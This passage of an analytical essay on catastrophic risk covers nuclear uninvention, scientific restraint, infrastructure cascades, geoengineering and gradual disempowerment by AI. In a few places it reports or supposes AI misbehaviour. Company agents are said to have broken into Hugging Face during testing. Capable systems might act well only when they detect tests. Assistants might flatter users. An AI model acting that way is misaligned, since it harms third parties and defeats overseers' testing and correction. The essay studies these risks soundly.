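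The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection against a system that causes harm during its developer's own tests, nor does it hold back a company that uses its AI to speed up its research. Defenders of the ordinary approach can reasonably answer that they already recommend better isolation and monitoring, and that engineers in every field learn from accidents of this kind. The incident is evidence that ordinary controls are not yet good enough, but it does not show whether they could become so.

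The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. With aircraft they mostly do, because a larger aircraft obeys the same physics and does not behave differently when it is inspected. A capable enough AI system might behave well in tests because it could tell that it was being tested. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. People could still learn from small failures, but the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe would be those that had hidden their failures.

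## Whether a dangerous invention can be held back or undone

The idea that nobody can put an invention back in the box combines four claims: people cannot erase knowledge, they come to depend on a technology once they use it, somebody else will invent it if the first inventor holds back, and attempts to control it fail once it exists. Any of these can be true while another is false. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* notes, even though its engineers still knew how to build them.

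### Whether people can forget how to make something

Bostrom wrote, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In his scenario where nuclear bombs are easy to make, even the collapse of civilisation does not remove the danger. The survivors would pass down the knowledge of how to make them, and if they lost it, physicists would find it again once research resumed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because building them requires tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied. Tacit knowledge exists only in people who have practised a skill, such as riding a bicycle, which hardly anyone learns from written instructions. It passes from person to person and disappears when the last people who have it die. If governments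 stopped designing and making bombs for about two generations, the textbooks and drawings would survive but much of the skill would not. Building a bomb would still be possible, but it would be more like inventing one again than copying one.

MacKenzie gives the evidence in detail in *Knowing Machines*, an essay collection that includes a version of the article. Some of it comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The laboratories had always had some of the world's fastest computers, but the interviewees said that even their best programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion's energy came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers used judgement to make up for what the programs left out, and a newcomer took about five years to develop that judgement to a useful level and perhaps ten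 to develop it fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The spread of the bomb is a separate test of whether instructions are enough to build one. If they are, a country with good instructions should be able to copy the weapon quickly. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet physicists set out simply to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. Iraq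 began a programme in the 1970s and bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and other specialised equipment abroad. By 1991 its engineers had produced at least five designs but still had no finished, practical one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Almost every country had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how much of the delay came from that and how much from designing the bomb. The designers had a motive for stressing judgement, because many of them wanted nuclear tests to continue and testing was how they trained that judgement. However, colleagues who favoured a test ban did not deny that judgement was important. Most of those interviewed had also worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, which leave much less room for error than crude ones. And the first tests by new nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, which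 weakens the case that the skill is hard to acquire.

A secret American experiment supports the same conclusion. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. By 1967 they had a design that specialists thought would work. But they did not have to build the bomb, and much of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie describes is needed for building one. Machinists have to shape the metal accurately, for instance, and technicians have to judge by eye whether a surface is clean enough to bond.

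Later events support the idea that a country can forget by accident how to make a weapon component. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed and most of the people who understood it had left, so engineers needed years to make the material again. Their eventual success fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualified conclusion. Since Hiroshima everybody has known that a bomb is possible, which encourages anyone who tries to build one. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work also preserve some of the relevant skills. People can still lose the ability to build a bomb quickly, and in a disarmed world the delay might give inspectors time to notice an attempt.

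The trial in which few beginners completed the laboratory work suggests that the need for skill slows people down in biology too. It offers much less protection with software. Somebody with a copy of an advanced AI model and suitable computers can run it without the rare expertise needed to train it.

### Whether use makes a technology permanent

People may also find a technology hard to give up because they have organised their lives around it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

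Leaded petrol is an example of a harmful invention that was eventually withdrawn. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors objected immediately, but convincing evidence of harm to whole populations took decades to gather, and by then car makers had designed engines around the fuel. This entrenchment greatly delayed the end of leaded petrol but did not prevent it, and the fuel harmed people in the meantime. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

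Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct, and to keep alternatives available. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is sensible for choosing a fuel or a type of power station, but less useful when the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

Some technologies never become entrenched. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, recalls that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to use hydrogen bombs to melt Arctic ice and dig harbours, and that other physicists spent years on a rocket driven by nuclear explosions. Anyone can still read about these plans, but nobody carries them out. The article concludes that bad ideas "don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned". That is true, but these plans were easy to abandon because no industry or army had come to rely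 on them. Nuclear weapons have the support of powerful institutions and of governments that believe they need them.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes those institutions into account by treating a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, organisations and beliefs about what the weapons mean. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as a country dismantles more of this system. A country that scrapped its warheads but kept its fuel plants, design teams and belief in deterrence could rearm fairly soon, while one that also gave those up would have to rebuild the whole system.

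### Whether somebody will invent it anyway

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and other works, Bostrom put forward the technological completion conjecture, a general form of the belief that holding back a technology is futile. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development continues. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a narrower version that covers only important and basic capabilities. This version is more believable, since nobody has a reason to build every machine that physics permits.

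The conjecture includes no date, so it is compatible with a long delay. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2 percent chance of making a certain discovery in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, and the average wait is about five and a half years. If nine of the ten stop work, the average wait rises to 50 years. Somebody eventually makes the discovery in both cases, but an extra 44 years might be enough to develop a defence. The benefit would be smaller if the remaining laboratory hired staff from the other nine, or worked harder because it no longer had competitors.

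Restraint is also fragile when a single decision can undo it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups in which each member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. It assumes that every member wants what is best for all. If each acts on personal judgement alone, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because the member who most underestimates the harm can act without the others.

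Suppose ten people are each able to release a dangerous invention, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With fifty people, it is about 92 percent. To keep the total risk for ten people down to 5 percent, each person's chance of making the mistake would have to be only about 1 in 200.

These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same misleading study, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the total risk would be closer to 5 percent than to 40. Scientists read the same journals but disagree about what they read, so the actual risk is probably somewhere between those two figures.

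Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the "winner's curse". The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if nine equally well-informed colleagues have chosen to withhold a result, a biologist who is about to publish it should consider what they may have noticed.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recommends giving weight to the judgement of the group. In the example, requiring at least six of the ten to agree to release would reduce the chance of a mistaken release to about 3 in a million. The rule has to be a majority and not a veto, because if any one of the ten could block a harmless discovery, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 40 percent of the time.

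*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who act without general consent have often done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle of conformity. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule for science. It is weaker where a release could kill millions, because history includes only cases that humanity survived. Mistakenly publishing a dangerous result also cannot be undone, while a useful result that was mistakenly withheld can usually be published later.

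### Whether control fails once a technology exists

Nuclear weapons offer mixed evidence for the claim that control fails after invention. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test. Spies helped, but Bostrom thinks the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without them. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, no terrorist group is believed to have had one, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, though the scarcity of the fuel made those efforts much easier.

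Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, made a broader case for control in reply to Joy, who had written that humanity was heading into the new century with no brakes. They thought he had made the common forecasting mistake of working out where a technology could lead while ignoring everything else that affects where it does lead. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car and that cheap atomic energy would abolish social classes and nations. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Technical problems, costs, rival fuel producers, protests and regulation had all limited construction. Brown and Duguid call this process "co-evolution" because technology and society change each other.

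Their main example of a technology being held back is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought its advance was unstoppable. Within a few years, European campaigners had created legal and political obstacles, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and some farmers had pulled up their crops because they feared nobody would buy them. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize was found where it was not supposed to be.

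Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who had concluded that food biotechnology was dead. That forecast was also wrong. Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on around 200 million hectares, mostly in the Americas, while Europe grows almost none. Public resistance strongly affected where people used the technology but did not stop its use.

This evidence does not fully answer Joy. Protests and lost sales influence companies that need customers, but not terrorists, and a boycott cannot recall an organism that has begun to spread by itself. Brown and Duguid suggest that the physical environment would limit any self-replicating thing. This is true of ordinary bacteria, but biologists dispute it for mirror bacteria. Brown and Duguid's argument is most convincing for the years before a technology is in wide use, when it still needs money, permission and buyers.

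### Restraint in practice

In February 1939, soon after nuclear fission was discovered, Leo Szilard began asking physicists to keep further results secret so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Several in the United States agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris refused, partly because related results were already coming out elsewhere. In March and April they published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Within days of the second article, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed after about two months because one group refused, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

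The second attempt, in 1940, went better. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to hold back sensitive papers. The results kept secret included Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite that was probably impure, judged the material unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake held Germany back. The secrecy also unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer mentioned fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

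The physicists restricted publication but not research, and some of those who had kept quiet went on to build the bomb. Molecular biologists went further in July 1974. Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, which would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium.

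The moratorium held for about seven months, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, which would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. The restrictions delayed some scientists by months and others by a couple of years.

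This was possible because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to lose sales. The request was also narrow, and scientists could expect to resume work once they had agreed on precautions. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA since then, but this does not show whether the precautions prevented one or the risk was always small.

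Mirror bacteria are the closest recent parallel. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues advised against creating them, though some of those who signed had hoped to do so themselves. By October 2026, this restraint had lasted less than two years. It has been easy so far because nobody was close to making a mirror cell and chemists can still study mirror molecules. It may become harder. A mirror ribosome, for example, would let chemists make mirror proteins for use as drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Zhu has already complained about sudden calls for limits on basic research, an early sign of this conflict. The restraint has not yet been tested by a laboratory that was able to make a mirror cell and wanted to.

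AI companies had much more to lose when they held back in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A few days later it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters.

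On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A company can bring in evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone it may fall behind. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

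As of early October, each AI pause had been one company's decision about its own systems, usually made after something had gone wrong. These pauses show that some restraint is possible despite commercial competition. But they were short or recent, and none bound a competitor, whereas the biologists of 1974 got their competitors to pause too, without any law.

### Determinism and the order of inventions

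Cremer and Kemp think that researchers who study existential risk have been too quick to give up on such restraint. They accuse the field's most influential approach of technological determinism, the view that technology advances along its own path whatever people decide. They say its leading writers treat dangerous inventions as if they came from outside society, and describe stopping them as very difficult, undesirable or impossible. Cremer and Kemp ask why so few researchers study how to stop dangerous technologies if most of the risk comes from ones that people are still developing.

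Cremer and Kemp also criticise a subtler argument, that competition between states will ensure the development of any technology with a large military or economic advantage. Early coal-fired steam engines were less efficient and reliable than water mills, but factory owners could put them in cities, where desperate workers were plentiful. For centuries before that, people had used steam engines and glass mainly in ceremonies. They conclude that social conditions affect which technologies succeed, and that rational competition only partly explains the outcome. These cases are better evidence about when and how people use a technology than about whether they can avoid inventing it, since people did make both in the end.

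Cremer and Kemp give weather modification as their example of deliberate restraint. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon over enemy supply routes. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such techniques, and they write that it seems to have curtailed further research. However, the convention allows peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain. The case is also only modest evidence that governments would give up a powerful weapon, because it is unclear how well the wartime programme worked, and governments give up a doubtful weapon more readily than one that could win a war.

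The usual reply to the charge is that the same researchers recommend differential technological development, or putting protective technologies first, which makes sense only if people can choose the order in which inventions arrive. Suppose a weapon is eight years away and the defence against it twelve, leaving four years of exposure. If governments delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the exposure disappears. Both inventions still arrive, so the plan is consistent with the completion conjecture.

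Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be dangerous and which protective. They also see no reason why adjusting the speed of many connected fields around the world should be easier than banning a few things outright. The moratorium of 1974 supports their second point, because the scientists involved only had to avoid a short list of experiments. But a ban on one line of research also changes the order of inventions, so the two policies are less opposed than Cremer and Kemp suggest.

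Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe has a reason to reject a permanent halt even if it were easy to enforce. Cremer and Kemp disagree and think a society could live well for a very long time without major technical progress. But Bostrom's view gives no reason to reject a delay of a few decades, which is all that differential development requires.

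It is still hard to tell dangerous research from protective research, and sometimes one project is both. Buller's team made mousepox deadlier and found treatments for it in the same series of experiments, so a ban on that work would have delayed both the weapon and the defence.

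## How dependence on technological systems enlarges a catastrophe

A technology can also be dangerous because people rely on it and then lose it. In 1859 an exceptionally strong solar storm disrupted the telegraph and did little other harm. A storm of the same strength today could do far more harm by cutting off electricity, and with it water, fuel and payments, for millions of people.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

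Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, separate these parts of a disaster with terms from disaster research. A hazard is the outside source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. A badly built house is vulnerable to earthquakes, for example, but it is exposed to them only if it stands in an earthquake zone. They write the relationship as a product:

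risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The formula shows that a moderate hazard can create a large risk, and that people can reduce a risk even when they can't stop the hazard. It can't be used to calculate risk, because nobody can measure its three factors on a common scale. Preparation also wouldn't help against some extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth.

Liu and colleagues think researchers have focused on hazards that could kill everyone directly and have neglected slower, duller paths to extinction, which they call "boring apocalypses". They sort vulnerabilities partly by how people are responsible for them. Some come from omission, such as the lack of alternative food sources for a volcanic winter. Others come from negligence, as when farmers around the world plant such similar crops that one disease could attack them all. A few are intentional.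 Intelligence agencies keep quiet about software flaws they hope to exploit, and nuclear states keep missiles ready to launch on warning because readiness strengthens deterrence.

This scheme is better for finding weaknesses than for ranking them. Almost any social problem could be listed as a contributor to existential risk, and Liu and colleagues include globalised diets and distrust of governments without estimating how much either contributes.

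### What early humans did not depend on

The survival bound assumes that natural hazards have been about equally dangerous throughout human history. Baum (2022) objects in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the hazards may have stayed roughly constant while human vulnerability has changed enormously.

Solar storms are his clearest example. Published estimates of how often a storm like the one in 1859 occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. At those rates, humans lived through between 400 and 2,000 such storms in 200,000 years, with practically no harm. That record is no evidence of how a power grid would fare in one.

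Small volcanic eruptions have become more disruptive for a similar reason. In 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull stopped air travel across northern Europe, though it erupted only about one twenty-thousandth as much material as Toba did some 74,000 years ago. Baum cites research that identified seven places where a moderate eruption could do outsized damage to the world economy. They include the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes much of the world's semiconductors.

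Because nuclear weapons exist, a natural event could also start a nuclear war if a military mistook it for hostile action. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning station in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum counted seven impacts of small asteroids or meteoroids between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction.

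Technology's effect on the risk from infectious disease is less clear. A germ that might once have wiped out one isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread everywhere by air travel. But modern medicine can stop diseases that early humans could not. Baum accepts that the risk from some hazards has probably fallen, and he leaves open how large the overall risk is.

His objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for human extinction. According to Baum, civilisation in any form has existed for only about 10,000 years and electrified societies for less than 150, so the survival of early humans does not show whether either would survive. A hazard that destroys machines without directly harming people could cause extinction only if nobody could live without the machines. Baum imagines a future with no subsistence farmers, but today hundreds of millions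 of people still grow much of their own food.

Baum suggests that it may be best to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risks. A researcher who wants to keep it could reply that his examples are mostly human-made risks, since a solar storm was harmless before people built power grids. On either view, dependence on technology creates the added danger.

### Two networks that need each other

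Dependence can enlarge a disaster through a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in the systems that rely on it. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents an influential model of this with two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Links join the nodes within each network at random. Each station also depends on one computer, which depends on that station for its electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

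A failure then spreads in a loop:

1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The remaining power network breaks into pieces. Every station outside the largest piece stops working, along with its computer.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the computer network. Every computer outside the largest piece stops working, along with its power station.
4. This breaks up the power network again, and the process continues until it does no further damage or no connected core remains.

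A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a connected core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive initial damage. With four links per node, that is 25 percent. For the coupled pair, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated a threshold of 2.4554/k, or about 61 percent. The pair therefore loses its connected core if 40 percent of its nodes fail at random, while a single network could lose almost 75 percent and still keep one.

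The two cases also differ in how the core fails. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing as the network loses nodes, but the coupled pair still has about 31 percent of its nodes in the working core at the threshold, and the slightest further damage destroys the core completely.

According to the paper's equations, a small difference in the initial damage can determine whether part of the system survives or all of it fails. If 62 percent of the nodes survive the initial damage, the cascade stops with about 37 percent still working. If 60 percent survive, the working share falls in stages to 53, 43, 39 and 36 percent, and eventually to zero.

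Hubs, or nodes with very many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures because they hold it together. In the coupled model, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Coupled networks with a few large hubs are more fragile than those with the same average number of links spread more evenly.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research, notes that near the threshold the damage grows very slowly before it accelerates, and that a small intervention during that time might stop the cascade. It also warns that these models are simplified. They show how a system might behave but do not predict the behaviour of any particular system.

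Real infrastructure differs from the model. A power station rarely depends on exactly one computer, and control systems usually have batteries. A part of the grid cut off from the rest can sometimes keep running by itself, and crews repair what has broken. Electrical failures can also spread beyond neighbouring parts of the grid, because when a line fails, the current takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

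Most importantly, the connections between the networks in the model only spread damage. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation of the Polish power grid with useful connections, in which a communication network could detect overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand in time. After 5 percent of the nodes failed at random, closer coupling made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could disable parts of the communication network. Coupling did harm only when each communication failure immediately shut down the generators and customers at that point, a design that Korkali and colleagues consider unrealistic.

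The 61 percent figure should therefore not be read as a fact about any country's grid. But more realistic models did not always show less vulnerability. In a separate comparison without a communication network, Korkali and colleagues found that the Polish grid looked more vulnerable in a model with realistic current flows than in a simple contagion model.

### How real systems failed and recovered

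On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltage. Generators disconnected when the voltage rose too high, which pushed the voltage up further and caused more generators to disconnect. Without power, trains stopped, card payments failed, and many mobile phone masts shut down once their batteries ran out.

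Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid by shortly after midnight and the Spanish one by about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse. They did this by restarting hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and by drawing electricity from France and Morocco, over connections that had not prevented the blackout.

Systems can also fail together without a cascade if they share a component. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Repairs took much longer because technicians had to restart many machines by hand, but about 97 percent were running again within a week.

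Backups can offer much less protection when they share a component. Suppose a hospital has two independent booking systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and cannot operate if both are down at once. The chance of that happening is at most 1 in 10,000. If both systems run the same security software, and that software has a 0.5 percent chance of disabling them both that year, the chance rises to about 1 in 200.

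A severe solar storm could do longer-lasting damage than either of these failures. Studies that Baum reviews estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 could cost up to trillions of dollars and take several years to recover from. The estimates vary widely, partly because it is unclear how many large transformers such a storm would destroy. These can take more than a year to replace, so losing hundreds of them might leave some regions without reliable power for months or longer. Operators might restart the grid within days if the storm only made the voltage collapse. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that voltage collapse was the more likely outcome.

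The best-known precedent is the geomagnetic storm of March 1989, which brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds. About six million people lost power, and most had it back after about nine hours. Baum found nothing in the existing studies to suggest that a storm like that of 1859 would cause civilisation to collapse, though nobody had examined the question directly. Stronger storms struck in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994, and researchers know much less about what a storm of that size would do today.

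Food is the most serious concern in a long failure. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure that stops the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In the model's first year, while farmers could ration existing stocks, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fell by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields were 35 to 48 percent below normal. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75 percent, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

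A loss of that size could cause a famine worse than any in history, but it would not necessarily starve half of humanity. Farmers feed more than a third of the world's crop calories to animals, and people could eat some of those crops instead. Redirecting the crops would require working transport and governments able to distribute the food, and the same failure could disable both.

The quick recoveries from the Iberian blackout and the CrowdStrike failure both depended on help from places that were unaffected. Spain could draw power from its neighbours, and most of the world's computers never received the faulty update. In a worldwide failure there would be nobody outside it to help, so these recovery times are weak evidence of how long one would last.

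### A technology that must keep running

Stratospheric geoengineering could create a dependence lasting generations. Aircraft would spray sulphate or similar particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. A small trial would be easy to stop, but after decades of heavy use, stopping could itself cause a disaster. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used geoengineering as a case study of existential risk and policy in 2014.

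The particles would offset warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. They settle out within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If spraying stopped for good, warming that had been held back for decades could arrive within ten years or so, which researchers call "termination shock". Ending a programme that offset 0.1 degrees would hardly matter, but ending one that offset 2 degrees could badly disrupt farming and ecosystems.

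The length of the interruption matters too. In a simple illustrative model, the particles decay exponentially with a time constant of one year, and surface temperature responds with a time constant of four years. After three months without spraying, 22 percent of the particles have gone, but less than 1 percent of the hidden warming has appeared. That share rises to about 8 percent after a year, 62 percent after five years and 89 percent after ten. The real climate responds more slowly in some respects, especially in the deep ocean, but the example shows why a break of a few months would be tolerable and one of several years might not be.

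Andy Parker and Peter Irvine reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 analysis of termination shock. They argued that operators would have some months to restart the programme before temperatures rose much. They thought it could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it together and maintained spare equipment.

In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe", in which a disaster such as a pandemic stops the spraying of aerosols that had been cooling the planet, and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. Baum later noted that a solar storm could have the same effect if it damaged the spraying equipment.

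Only a very large disaster would stop geoengineering aircraft from spraying for long enough to change the climate rapidly. By January 2022 Covid-19 had killed more than 12 million people by one estimate, or over one in a thousand worldwide, yet power stations and cargo flights kept operating. A disaster that prevented every capable country from flying a modest fleet of aircraft for several years would already be close to a general collapse. Geoengineering is therefore unlikely to turn a moderate disaster into a global one. The greater danger is that it could make recovery from a global disaster much harder, because survivors would have to grow food in a rapidly changing climate.

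### Dependence on AI

The harm in these cases comes from a system that stops working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that dependence on AI could do harm while everything keeps working. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

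If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, people would lose the influence they have because companies and states depend on their work. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that did not. A state that raised its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses in one area could also spread to others, since companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this loss of influence could be effectively irreversible and therefore an existential catastrophe.

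Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95 percent of spending at first and AI systems direct 5 percent, and human-directed spending grows by 2 percent a year while AI-directed spending grows by 10 percent. After 39 years the two are equal, even though human-directed spending has more than doubled. People might not notice the loss of influence because they would be getting richer. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can no longer afford basic necessities.

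An online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the end of wages would not by itself transfer wealth to machines. People would still own the companies and computers and receive the income from them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Since ownership is very unequal, this would probably concentrate power in a small group, which would be a serious danger but would not disempower all of humanity.

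According to the critique, it is also unclear why the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control. Honest AI systems that did what the leaders wanted would warn them, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. The critique concludes that the loss of all human power is plausible mainly if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users do not share. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

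This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who own little. It also relies on a sharp distinction between aligned and misaligned systems. An assistant could do what each user asked and still help draw two rival companies or armies into a contest neither wanted. The critique itself describes an intermediate case in which competition rewards systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks. According to the critique, this is possible but perhaps unstable, because people could use AI to improve alignment.

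According to the critique, gradual change would also give people time to respond. This assumes they would recognise the problem while they could still correct it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because the same process could weaken the institutions people would need to respond. The Collingridge dilemma applies too, since companies and governments might have reorganised around AI by the time the harm was clear.

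Relying on AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, which are that people have lost effective influence over important decisions and that they have no realistic means of regaining it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights meets neither condition if the council can still replace the software. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, likewise holds that deferring to a machine is harmful only when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements and actions that are not really their own. The study suggests a link between this harm and the larger disempowerment scenario, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while the teams' work drifts away from human values.

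### Whether the world is becoming more fragile

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) makes the general case that dependence on technological systems is dangerous. He presents the idea as a possible special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which the danger comes from complexity rather than from a single destructive invention. Competition rewards efficiency, and spare capacity looks wasteful until it is needed, so companies hold smaller stocks and rely on the same few suppliers. The whole system also becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. If this continues, a shock that an earlier society would have absorbed could eventually bring the system down.

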